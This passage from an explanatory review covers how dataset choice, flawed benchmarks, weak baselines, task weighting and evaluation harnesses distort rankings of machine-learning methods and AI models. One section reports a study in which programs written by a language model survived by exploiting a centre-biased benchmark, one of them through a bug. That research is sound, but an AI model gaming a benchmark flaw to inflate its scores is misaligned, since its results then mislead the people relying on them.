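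Boulesteix and colleagues also calculate that a researcher needs 43 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Most of the comparisons they reviewed used between two and 11 datasets. A three-point difference is less than half of t, well within the range where the choice of datasets can reverse a ranking.

The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. Datasets often come in families, and if several share a property that suits A, they aren't independent draws. Most papers also compare more than two methods, and it is harder to find datasets on which a method beats a dozen rivals at once.

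### Thirteen forecasting methods

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change the ranking of 13 forecasting methods, seven of them classical statistical methods and six neural networks. They report using 13 datasets, although their summary table lists 14. The data include series from forecasting competitions, tourism figures and road traffic. Roque and colleagues ranked the methods by percentage error on subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets that favoured each method most.

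With four selectively chosen datasets, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, seven methods could come first and 12 could reach the top three. Roque and colleagues report that going from three to six datasets cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Even with six, ten methods could reach the top three. Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets.

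Some methods gained far more than others from the choice of datasets. Informer and TCN, two of the neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Informer could come first on as many as five chosen datasets, and TCN on six. NHITS and ETS had the best median ranks over the whole collection, but Informer and TCN each ranked above NHITS on the subsets that favoured them.

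The model predicts this because t is specific to each pair of methods and is larger when one of them is erratic. Selection therefore favours erratic methods over steady ones of the same average quality. Mean-reversion strategies are a clear example, since OLMAR's results varied widely across the ten later groups of stocks.

The 46% is the share of methods that have at least one favourable set of four datasets among the 715 that can be chosen from 13. It is not the chance that a paper using four datasets names the wrong winner. Roque and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat, because their definition of cherry-picking includes choosing a few datasets at random.

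### A useless method with twenty wins

The deliberately silly method that Dau and colleagues invented, which deletes the first quarter of every time series, shows that selection can rescue even a method with no merit. On the 20 datasets they picked, the deletion lowered the error rate by 2.7 percentage points on average. On just one of the datasets they left out, it raised the error rate by 23 points, which is more than two fifths of the 20 gains added together. (The method officially won on only 19 of the 85 datasets because one of the 20 gains was below their threshold of one point.)

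An ordinary statistical test would not have exposed the problem, because it assumes that nobody chose the datasets by their results. Under that assumption, if two methods are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all 20 datasets is about one in a million, so a reader would reasonably rule out luck. But if somebody did choose the datasets by their results, the 20 wins show only that the archive contained 20 datasets on which that method wins.

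Selecting favourable datasets worked because the method was so similar to its only rival. Deleting a quarter of the data makes little difference on many datasets and happens to help on some. If Dau and colleagues had compared the method with the best classifiers of the time, they would probably have found far fewer than 20 datasets that favoured it.

### Methods that selection can't rescue

Anomaly detection means finding unusual cases in data, such as fraudulent payments. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven fairly simple detectors on a collection of 690 datasets. They ranked the detectors under 1,016 set-ups, varying the datasets, the scoring measure, the detectors' settings and the random numbers used. Most set-ups used 100 randomly chosen datasets.

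Five of the seven detectors came first in more than 10% of the set-ups. Anyone who wanted to show one of these five as the best would have needed to try at most eight random set-ups. Of the other two, HBOS came first once and CBLOF never did.

CBLOF's failure to rank first fits the model. Its average rank was 4.88, against 3.37 for the best detector, KNN. A detector's rank typically had a standard deviation of about 0.34 places between set-ups. If the two ranks vary independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.48 places, so CBLOF would overtake KNN only if the gap moved more than three standard deviations from its average. That should happen in about one in 1,000 set-ups, and CBLOF would also have to beat the other five detectors to rank first.

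These results don't isolate the choice of datasets, because the detectors' settings also had a large effect. The scoring measure mattered less, and the random numbers hardly at all. But Klüttermann and colleagues drew their datasets at random, which moves a ranking much less than picking the most favourable ones would. Even with 100 datasets the winner often changes, so the leading detectors must be very close in general quality. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200, though they found that each added dataset helps less because the uncertainty from the settings remains.

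### Choosing datasets without looking at the results

Using only a few datasets does much less harm if the people choosing them haven't seen the results. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) took full tables of results for three fields and checked how well a subset of the datasets reproduced the overall ranking. It measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

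The time series classification results covered 35 methods on 112 datasets. Rankings from random subsets of two to 20 datasets had an average correlation of about 0.92 with the full ranking. The best selection strategy, which used only properties of the data to choose datasets as different from one another as possible, reached 0.95 with five datasets. The results were similar for models that turn text into numerical representations, but weaker for recommender systems, where random subsets averaged about 0.83 and no strategy improved on random choice by this measure.

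These are averages, and a researcher who chooses only one set of datasets may be unlucky. In time series classification, a typical strategy needed five datasets to reach a correlation of 0.90 on average, but 11 to reach it in nearly all trials. For recommender systems, no strategy met the stricter goal with 20 of the 30 datasets.

Two rankings can also be highly correlated when different methods come first. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which in its usual form is 1 if the best method stays first and 0.5 if it drops to second. For random subsets of datasets in time series classification, it averaged only about 0.63. A few datasets are therefore often enough to separate good methods from bad ones, but not to identify the best, and most papers that introduce a method claim that it ranks first.

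Gusev and Zaytsev compared each subset with the full collection it came from, so their results can't show whether the full collection is a fair sample. Five well-chosen datasets from a biased archive would reproduce its bias.

### What authors actually did

The most favourable subset shows how far a comparison could be distorted, but few researchers would search through hundreds of subsets to find it. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, tried to imitate more ordinary behaviour. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, run on 18 datasets. They considered nine choices of datasets that a researcher could have justified, such as using only those with relatively many patients. Together with two scoring measures, four ways to fill in missing results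 and four ways to combine results across datasets, these choices gave 288 versions of the study.

Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. The choice of datasets and scoring measure had the largest effects.

Nießl and colleagues then imagined a researcher who changes one part of the study at a time and keeps whichever option is best for a favoured method. For 11 of the 13 methods, the favoured method reached its best rank in any version of the study or came one place below it. Only two methods needed more than two changes to the original study. When the researcher started with the choice of datasets, many methods needed no other change. So a few defensible choices can be enough to distort a ranking badly.

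This still doesn't show how often researchers behave this way, but published papers offer some indirect evidence. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed papers that introduced new methods and found that they often reported the new method as better than existing ones and never as worse. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* notes that six of its 28 studies gave results for only some of the datasets they had mentioned or described. Neither finding shows why the authors reported what they did. As Dau and colleagues point out, an outsider can rarely tell whether the authors chose a subset fairly.

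Buchka and colleagues found that new methods won 95% of comparisons in the papers that introduced them and 64% in later ones. Selection could produce roughly this gap if each team ran three independent comparisons, each with a 64% chance of success, and reported the most favourable one. The new method would lose all three about 5% of the time (0.36³), so 95% of the papers would report a win.

Three attempts are far fewer than the 715 subsets in the forecasting example, so the calculation shows that mild selection would be enough to produce the gap. It doesn't show that teams made three attempts, since the gap has other possible causes. The newer methods in that survey still won most of the later comparisons, which suggests that most of them were in the part of the model where leads shrink.

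PINSPlus and NEMO, the two methods for grouping cancer patients, reversed order in the cross-design experiment by Nießl and colleagues. On the 34 datasets from the PINSPlus paper, PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in 25 and NEMO in 16. With the NEMO paper's ten datasets and scoring rules, NEMO did best on this criterion and PINSPlus was among the three worst. Each team's published choices, including how it prepared the data, therefore favoured its own method.

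### When the benchmark comes from a different population

The model assumes that the reported and fresh datasets come from the same population, but the portfolio results are too extreme to fit that assumption. Across Moon and colleagues' ten later groups of stocks, OLMAR's daily lead over buy-and-hold before costs averaged 0.02 percentage points, with a maximum of 0.11. The largest of ten draws is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so t, the standard deviation, is roughly 0.06 points. OLMAR's lead on NYSE(O) was 0.63 points, about ten standard deviations above the average of the later groups.

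Searching among groups like these would not realistically find such a series. Choosing the best of 1,000 groups would add only about 3.2t, for a lead of around 0.2 points, so NYSE(O) must differ from the later groups in some more basic way. A field can therefore get a far more misleading benchmark by taking all its data from one unusual source than by picking favourable datasets from a representative collection.

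## Machine learning fields where better datasets overturned earlier results

Other fields have also relied on benchmarks with an unusual property that suited some methods. In optimisation and in machine learning on graphs, researchers later removed that property and reran the same methods, which nobody can do with historical prices. Disputes over anomaly detection, forecasting and recommender systems look similar but stem more from weak baselines or faulty labels than from the choice of datasets.

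### Optimisers that drift to the centre

Many design problems require minimising a function, such as how far a roof sags under its own weight, that can only be evaluated one point at a time. An optimisation algorithm picks a point in a box-shaped search region, evaluates the function there and uses the result to choose further points. Researchers often compare such algorithms on a set of classic test functions. Most of these functions have their minimum at or very near zero in every variable, which is also the centre of the box.

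If a test function has its minimum at zero, an algorithm can appear to solve it without searching at all. Suppose one of the algorithm's steps multiplies every coordinate of a point by 0.9. After 200 such steps, the coordinates are less than a billionth of their original size, whatever the function looks like.

Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested for this by shifting each function sideways by 10% of the width of the box. The shift doesn't change the function's shape, so a sound algorithm should do about equally well before and after. Kůdela used 13 functions of 30 variables and flagged an algorithm if its error grew more than tenfold on average (geometric mean). Of 90 algorithms published between 1987 and 2022, 47 were flagged, the earliest of those 47 dating from 2012. One of the 13 functions has its minimum far from the centre, and shifting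 it made little difference even to a flagged algorithm, which supports the explanation.

One flagged algorithm is RKO, the Runge Kutta optimiser of 2021. Kůdela's error figures allow a comparison with LSHADE, a strong algorithm from 2014, and the basic 1997 version of differential evolution.

| RKO's opponent | Original functions | Shifted functions |
|---|---|---|
| LSHADE | 6 wins, 4 ties, 3 losses | 13 losses |
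| Differential evolution | 13 wins | 11 wins, 2 losses |

Shifting the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in small dips, raised RKO's error from practically zero to 29.9, but LSHADE's only from 10.8 to 11.0. The same change therefore reversed RKO's ranking against a strong rival but mostly just shrank its lead over a weak one. Kůdela's title is stronger than these figures justify, since RKO still beat a standard method on most of the shifted functions.

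*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) reports a larger reversal. Harris hawks optimisation, which is popular in building design studies, had the best average rank of 11 algorithms, 1.6, on the centred functions with 30 variables. It came last on every shifted and rotated function. Rotation makes the variables interact, so the shift may not explain the whole fall, but in Kůdela's earlier test, which only shifted the functions, the algorithm's error grew by a factor of about 160,000. The switch also benefited Ambrosini, whose own algorithm came first on the new functions.

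Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, tried to reproduce how a benchmark comes to favour such algorithms. They had a language model write and revise optimisation programs, and kept those with the best scores. They ran this process 20 times on centred functions and 20 times on functions whose minimum moved at random, with the same instructions each time. In tests with ten variables, they flagged five of the 20 final programs from the centred runs and none from the others. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.094 after correction), and the team had added runs after looking at initial results.

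The history of the runs is more informative, though it also rests on few cases. A flagged program took the lead at some point in six of the centred runs and kept it to the end in five. In the shifted runs, a flagged program took the lead in three but never kept it to the end. The language model proposed flawed programs in both settings, but they survived only where the benchmark rewarded them. Hooker had described much the same process among human researchers.

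One of the five survivors owed its score to a bug. It created some candidate points as rows of zeros and never filled them in, so it always tested the exact centre. When Xu and colleagues fixed this, its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.80 to 0.44 on centred functions but stayed at about 0.44 on shifted ones. Another survivor started at the centre, which was a sensible choice. Starting at a random point instead cut its score on shifted functions from 0.50 to 0.23, probably because the centre is never very far from a minimum that could be anywhere in the box.

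The problem is still common. *On the Performance of Metaheuristics* (2020) had already described the drift in one popular algorithm, yet in November 2026 Xu and colleagues flagged 149 of 325 human-designed algorithms from two Python libraries. Such libraries keep old algorithms, so this figure reflects what users can download more than what researchers now invent. The team flagged only six of 312 published algorithms written by language models, plausibly because developers selected most of the 312 on newer test suites, whose minima usually lie away from the centre.

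### Graphs with duplicated pages

A graph neural network predicts a label for each node in a network from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Many researchers believed that standard versions work well only when neighbours tend to share a label, so they designed specialised models for networks where neighbours' labels tend to differ. They usually tested these models on the same six networks. In two of them, squirrel and chameleon, the nodes are Wikipedia articles connected by links, and each article's label is one of five traffic levels.

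Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that more than half of the articles in both networks were duplicates. In one group, 48 articles had the same monthly traffic and the same 15 neighbours. The datasets themselves were contaminated because copies appeared in both the training and test sets, so a model could label a test article by finding a training article with the same links.

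The team removed the duplicates and reran 17 models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the rank in brackets.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN (specialised) | 68.9 (1) | 35.9 (10) | 77.9 (1) | 40.6 (4) |
| GloGNN (specialised) | 61.2 (3) | 35.1 (14) | 70.0 (3) | 25.9 (17) |
| FAGCN (specialised) | 47.6 (4) | 41.1 (1) | 64.2 (5) | 41.9 (1) |
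| GCN (standard) | 39.1 (6) | 39.5 (2) | 50.2 (10) | 40.9 (3) |

FSGNN was 30 percentage points more accurate than GCN on the original squirrel network but almost four points less accurate on the filtered one. FAGCN's lead over GCN shrank from 8.6 points to 1.6. On filtered chameleon, the accuracy of FSGNN, FAGCN and GCN varied by three or four points between repetitions, so the three are practically tied.

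Matching links could help a model rank highly. An ordinary neural network that received each article's list of links as extra input came second on both original networks. It had no special way of combining information from neighbours, but it could recognise two articles with the same list. On the filtered networks it ranked fourth and twelfth.

Platonov and colleagues also built five new networks from sources such as product purchases and a question-answering website. Standard graph networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places, and FSGNN took the other two, including one first place. They concluded that recent progress on this problem had been largely illusory. But they had also strengthened the standard models with extra layers and other common improvements. This doesn't affect the comparison of original and filtered data, which used the same models on both, but the results on the new networks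 reflect better baselines as well as better data.

Later work suggests that poor tuning, as well as bad data, had hidden how well the standard models did against the specialised ones. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, tuned GCN more thoroughly and raised its accuracy on filtered squirrel from 38.7% to 45.0%, which put it first. On one of the five new networks, the gain was 17.6 points.

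Both problems persist. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) acknowledges the duplicates but uses the original networks in its main table because they are standard, and puts the filtered results in an appendix. GCN reaches only 35.6% on filtered chameleon in that appendix, whereas Luo and colleagues obtained 46.3%.

The latest methods are graph models pretrained on other data. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them with well-tuned standard networks on ten newer datasets. Six never matched the standard networks. The other three, which rely on pretraining with many synthetic datasets, usually did better, and one, GraphPFN, came first on all ten after further training on each. Some of the evaluators had worked on both GraphPFN and the benchmark,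 so an independent test would be valuable.

### Trivial and mislabelled anomalies

Time series anomaly detectors identify unusual stretches in a sequence of measurements, such as a fault in a machine's sensor readings. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the few public benchmarks that most papers used, including sets from Yahoo and NASA. Many anomalies were trivial to find, some labels were wrong, and anomalies were unrealistically frequent. The anomalies also tended to come near the end of a recording, as happens when a machine runs until it breaks, which helps any detector that tends to flag late points.

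One deep-learning detector had a reported accuracy above 0.90 on part of the Yahoo data, but according to Wu and Keogh, a single line of code reproduces much of that result. Data on which almost any method works can't show whether a complex detector is better than a simple one, and wrong labels can even count its correct detections as errors. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) had raised a similar concern about anomaly detection in general, noting that papers often reported far higher accuracy than the average across its own large collection of benchmarks.

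The datasets and their labels were clearly flawed here. Such flaws show that a ranking is unreliable, but a different ranking on sound data would be stronger evidence against it. The leading methods might keep their order on harder data, or that order might always have been mostly noise. The comparison by Klüttermann and colleagues suggests the latter, though it is not specifically about time series.

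### Long-horizon forecasting

Long-horizon forecasting means predicting hundreds of future values of a series, such as hourly electricity use. *It's TIME* (2026) recounts that early deep-learning studies each chose their own four to six datasets, until the field settled on a standard collection. Researchers then adapted the Transformer, the network design behind language models, and reported steady gains on that collection.

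In 2022, Zeng and colleagues compared these Transformers with simple linear models, which calculate each forecast as a weighted sum of past values. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) reports that the linear models could outperform the Transformers on the standard benchmarks. Overturning the earlier conclusion required no new data, so the main fault in the earlier work was the lack of a strong, simple competitor. Similarly, in portfolio selection, SMR and SMAR matched far more elaborate rules on the standard price series.

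The linear models may still have succeeded partly because the datasets suited them, since a weighted sum of past values works well on series with regular daily or weekly cycles. Roque and colleagues showed that forecasting rankings also depend heavily on which datasets a paper uses.

The debate has since moved to foundation models, which developers train on many series in advance so that users can apply them to a new series without further training. Jerome and Simon compared six versions of these models with four older methods on 30 datasets, giving the older methods between 2% and 100% of the available training data.

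| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Foundation model ahead at every amount of training data | 16 |
| Older method catches up with at most 5% of the data | 6 |
| Older method catches up with 20% or more | 8 |

On two of the last eight datasets, the foundation model regained the lead once the older methods had all the data. With full training data, foundation models led on 18 of the 30 datasets and older methods on 12. Jerome and Simon also tried to predict a dataset's category from its length, seasonality and two other properties. Their predictions were right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common category. Users therefore can't easily tell in advance which kind of method will suit their data.

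This comparison has biases in both directions. On each dataset, it compares the best of six foundation models with the best of four older methods, both chosen by their test results, which gives the foundation models more chances to win. The datasets are also public and well known, so the foundation models' training data may include some of them. On the other hand, two of the older methods used at most the latest 200 data points to fit their parameters. The results don't support a general claim for either side, but they show that pretrained models have an advantage on many datasets, especially when a series has little history. The linear models' win over the Transformers of 2022 no longer indicates which forecasting method is best.

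Researchers still disagree about what makes a good forecasting benchmark. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that fixed datasets and forecast lengths (usually 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps) encourage researchers to pursue a lower benchmark error instead of a more useful forecast. *QuitoBench* (2026) points out that half of the series in GIFT-Eval, a large newer collection, have fewer than 200 points, too few for testing models that use a long history. Its own collection balances series across eight combinations of trend, seasonality and predictability. But all of its series come from application traffic at the payment company Alipay, so they may share some other peculiarity that the balancing doesn't address.

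### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a user will want from the past choices of that user and others. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 recent methods from leading conferences, only seven of which could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Simple rules, such as recommending whatever people with similar tastes have chosen, often beat six of those seven.

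A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), compared neural methods from 2015 to 2018 with a consistent set of simple baselines. For 11 of the 12 neural methods that the team could reproduce, at least one simple method performed better. None of the more complex neural methods consistently beat older learning methods such as matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers.

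Weak competitors in the original papers seem to have been the main cause, since adding stronger ones changed the verdict in the replications. The test is somewhat harsh, because a neural method fails it if any of several simple rivals does better. The results also don't show how today's recommenders compare with simple rules. Dataset choice remains a separate problem in this field, and Gusev and Zaytsev found small selections of datasets relatively unreliable.

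### Reversal or shrinkage

Only the optimisation and graph cases contain clear ranking reversals on changed data, and both also contain cases of shrinkage.

| Field | Main fault | What happened to the earlier lead |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Minima at the centre | Reversal for Harris hawks, and for RKO against LSHADE; mostly shrinkage for RKO against differential evolution |
| Graph networks | Duplicates, then poor tuning | Reversal for FSGNN against GCN on squirrel; shrinkage for FAGCN against GCN |
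| Anomaly detection | Trivial data and wrong labels | Unknown, since the critique did not establish a new ranking |
| Forecasting | Weak baselines | Lost to linear models on the standard benchmarks |
| Recommenders | Weak baselines | Lost to simple methods in replications |

Even the reversal in graph learning is narrower than it looks. FSGNN beat plain GCN on four of the five new networks, although it usually trailed the stronger standard models. The duplicates had given it a very large false advantage, but it was also a fairly good model.

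The optimisation case is closest to online portfolio selection. In both, a regular feature of the shared data favoured methods that relied on it, and those methods did badly where it was missing. The evidence is clearer in optimisation because Kůdela changed only the position of the minimum, whereas later price series differ from NYSE(O) in many ways. But a minimum at zero is only a convenience for whoever writes the function, while at least some of the price reversals in the old series were probably real.

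## Task choice in evaluation suites for general AI models

A suite of varied tasks should be less likely to favour particular methods than a set of test functions that nearly all have their minimum at zero, because a quirk in one task affects only part of the total score. But the ranking can still depend on which tasks the suite's organisers include, how much weight they give each one, which software they use to connect the model to the test, and which results developers publicise.

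*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked 55 models on different selections of tasks from SuperGLUE, a 2019 suite of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in the order of the leading models. The other 49 models never came first, whereas nearly half of the forecasting methods that Roque and colleagues tested could win on four well-chosen datasets. Many of the 55 models were also variants of one design, the Transformer, so their scores were likely to be close.

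### From task scores to one ranking

The simplest way to combine results is a weighted average. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on office work, while model B scores 70 and 68. With equal weights, A leads 70 to 69. If coding counts for 40% instead of 50%, B leads 68.8 to 68. The right weights depend on what the user needs.

Published weights can also mislead. A task on which scores range from 20 to 90 affects the average far more than one on which every model scores between 85 and 90, even if both have the same weight. As models approach the maximum on a task, that task gradually stops influencing the ranking.

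Some suites avoid this problem by using only each task's ranking of the models. They score a model by its win rate, the share of its head-to-head comparisons with other models, task by task, that it wins. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and show that win rates have a different weakness.

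In Zhang and Hardt's example, four of nine tasks rank three models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If a model earns a win each time it beats another model on a task, A and B tie with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model, D, which loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six, puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16, although every task still ranks A, B and C in the same order. (Zhang and Hardt give A 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) A version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, shows that with at least three tasks and three models, any rule that uses only rankings must sometimes let other models affect the order of two models, unless it lets a single task decide the whole order or can place one model above another that beats it on every task.

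Zhang and Hardt looked for the same effect in eleven real suites by adding weaker models to the leading fifth. In more than half of the suites, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the ranking or more. However, in seven of the eleven, the leading fifth contained only about five models, so half the ranking means two places.

A third approach estimates a single general capability for each model. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, the index fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. This allows comparisons between models that were tested on different benchmarks, but it assumes that a single number describes each model well.

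### Changing the mix of questions

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduced BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject and skill. The paper tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 of the English questions. It then drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the subject proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. It repeated this 100 times.

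A model's average accuracy differed by 3.4 percentage points between the most and least favourable of the four mixtures, and by 5.0 points in a parallel test in Korean. Much of this may be because some mixtures are easier for every model. But the models' ranks also changed, and the difference in a model's ranks was statistically significant in 53% of the comparisons between two mixtures. With 100 repetitions, however, even very small changes can be statistically significant.

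Changing the subject altogether had a larger effect. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 reversed their order between science questions and questions on art and sports. On a test the team assembled for a legal chatbot, the top two models from a general test swapped places, and the smaller one came first.

Benchmarks with similar aims can differ widely in the subjects they cover. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, but only about a quarter of Chatbot Arena. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76% of the questions are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on the Korean test may therefore be weaker in Korean or in those subjects. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that rankings vary substantially from subject to subject even within the English MMLU.

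### Varied tasks make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt found that adding more kinds of task to a suite, which its designers might do to solve this problem, can make the overall ranking easier to disturb. They measured how much the rankings differ between tasks, from 0 if all tasks give the same order to 1 if the orders are unrelated. They then replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it works like reducing the task's weight. They searched for the combination of such changes that disturbed the overall ranking most.

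| Suite | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE, its predecessor | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, top 100 models | 0.82 | 54% |

The more the tasks' rankings differed, the more pairs could reverse, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two measures. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because weights can't change the order if all tasks give the same one.

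These percentages describe a worst case in which some tasks lose about 99% of their weight. When no task could lose more than half its weight, the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard was still reversed, and one model moved about 45 places out of 100. The top 100 models there had similar scores, which makes such jumps easier.

When Zhang and Hardt divided the image benchmark ImageNet into 20 random groups of classes and treated each as a task, reweighting the tasks had almost no effect on the ranking of models. This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet's rankings stay much the same even when the data changes a lot. But a designer can also get a stable ranking by dropping every task that ranks models differently from the rest, which leaves a suite that measures fewer things and can be a poor sample of what users do.

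### Near-ties

Neighbouring models on leaderboards often differ by less than one percentage point. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how well such small leads hold up when the questions change. For five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi), they identified questions on which one family does better or worse than its models' general pattern of ability predicts. They kept the half of each benchmark's questions on which these differences were smallest. They chose the questions using models from one group of uploaders and ranked models from another, to avoid fitting the selection to the models under test.

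The overall ranking barely changed. Its correlation with the original was between 0.90 and 0.95 on all five benchmarks, and only 2.5–4.2% of pairs of models from different families reversed order. Reversals were much more common among pairs whose scores were within one percentage point of each other. The table compares the selected questions with random halves of the same benchmark that had a similar mix of subjects and difficulty.

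| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed, selected questions | Near-ties reversed, random halves |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the original order did not predict the new one at all, half of the pairs would reverse. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than a point between two families was therefore almost useless for predicting their order on more neutral questions. Near-ties on WinoGrande reversed just as often, but they did so equally often when questions were selected at random. On the other four benchmarks, the selected questions also caused more reversals than random selection did when Zheng and Yang counted all pairs up to five points apart, so the problem isn't limited to near-ties.

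No family gained on every benchmark, whereas the standard price series in the portfolio case repeatedly favoured one kind of rule. The selected questions aren't necessarily a better test either, because a family may do well on certain questions through a real skill that matters to users.

Two models can score differently on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to skill. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. On a set of 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, two versions of a Mistral model differed by only four correct answers. Yet one was about 30 points more accurate when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points more accurate when it was C. Reordering the options alone might have produced a clear winner.

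The team also estimated how much of each model's total came from such tendencies. Leaving out this contribution moved two models that were only 14 correct answers apart by hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. The pattern was stronger when the scoring software compared option letters than when it compared the full text of the options, so part of it comes from the software.

### The same tasks with different software

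The set-up can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive games by playing them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures from the organisation ARC Prize quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Another of his posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up.

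ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't specify the set-up. The page's score for the earlier GPT-6 matches what that model achieved with an adapted set-up, so Claude's 97.72% probably comes from an adapted set-up too.

| Set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 79% | Claude, by 8.7 points |
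| Adapted to each developer's models (probably, for Claude) | 100% | 97.7% | GPT, by 2.3 points |

If that reading is right, changing the software reversed the ranking even though the games stayed the same. Comparing GPT-6.2's adapted score with Claude's standard score would be even worse, because it would give GPT a 21-point lead.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two set-ups differ. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. This raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The amount of reasoning also barely affected the score in the adapted set-up, where results ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across all reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard one.

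A common interface is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, while an adapted one comes closer to showing what customers can get from a developer's own tools. But identical conditions can put some models at a disadvantage. A model trained to rely on its saved reasoning will do badly if the software discards that reasoning. The news site The Decoder describes an earlier dispute over this, in which OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software after the model scored 7.8% on the official set-up. ARC Prize defended the standard set-up as the fairer comparison, and now reports results from both.

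### Choosing which results to publish

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores they have selected. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% in its opening paragraph. ARC Prize published both this score and a lower one on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so readers could easily find the lower figure. Results that a developer obtains privately and never releases are a more serious problem.

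*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented such a case on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few large developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about two standard errors too high. This is the earlier selection model, applied to versions of an AI model instead of datasets. The error shrinks if voting continues after the release. An advantage remains if the versions really differ in how well they please Arena voters, because the developer has chosen the one that best fits this particular test.

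Singh and colleagues also found that the large developers received far more data from the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of questions that Arena users ask.

### The case for a general factor

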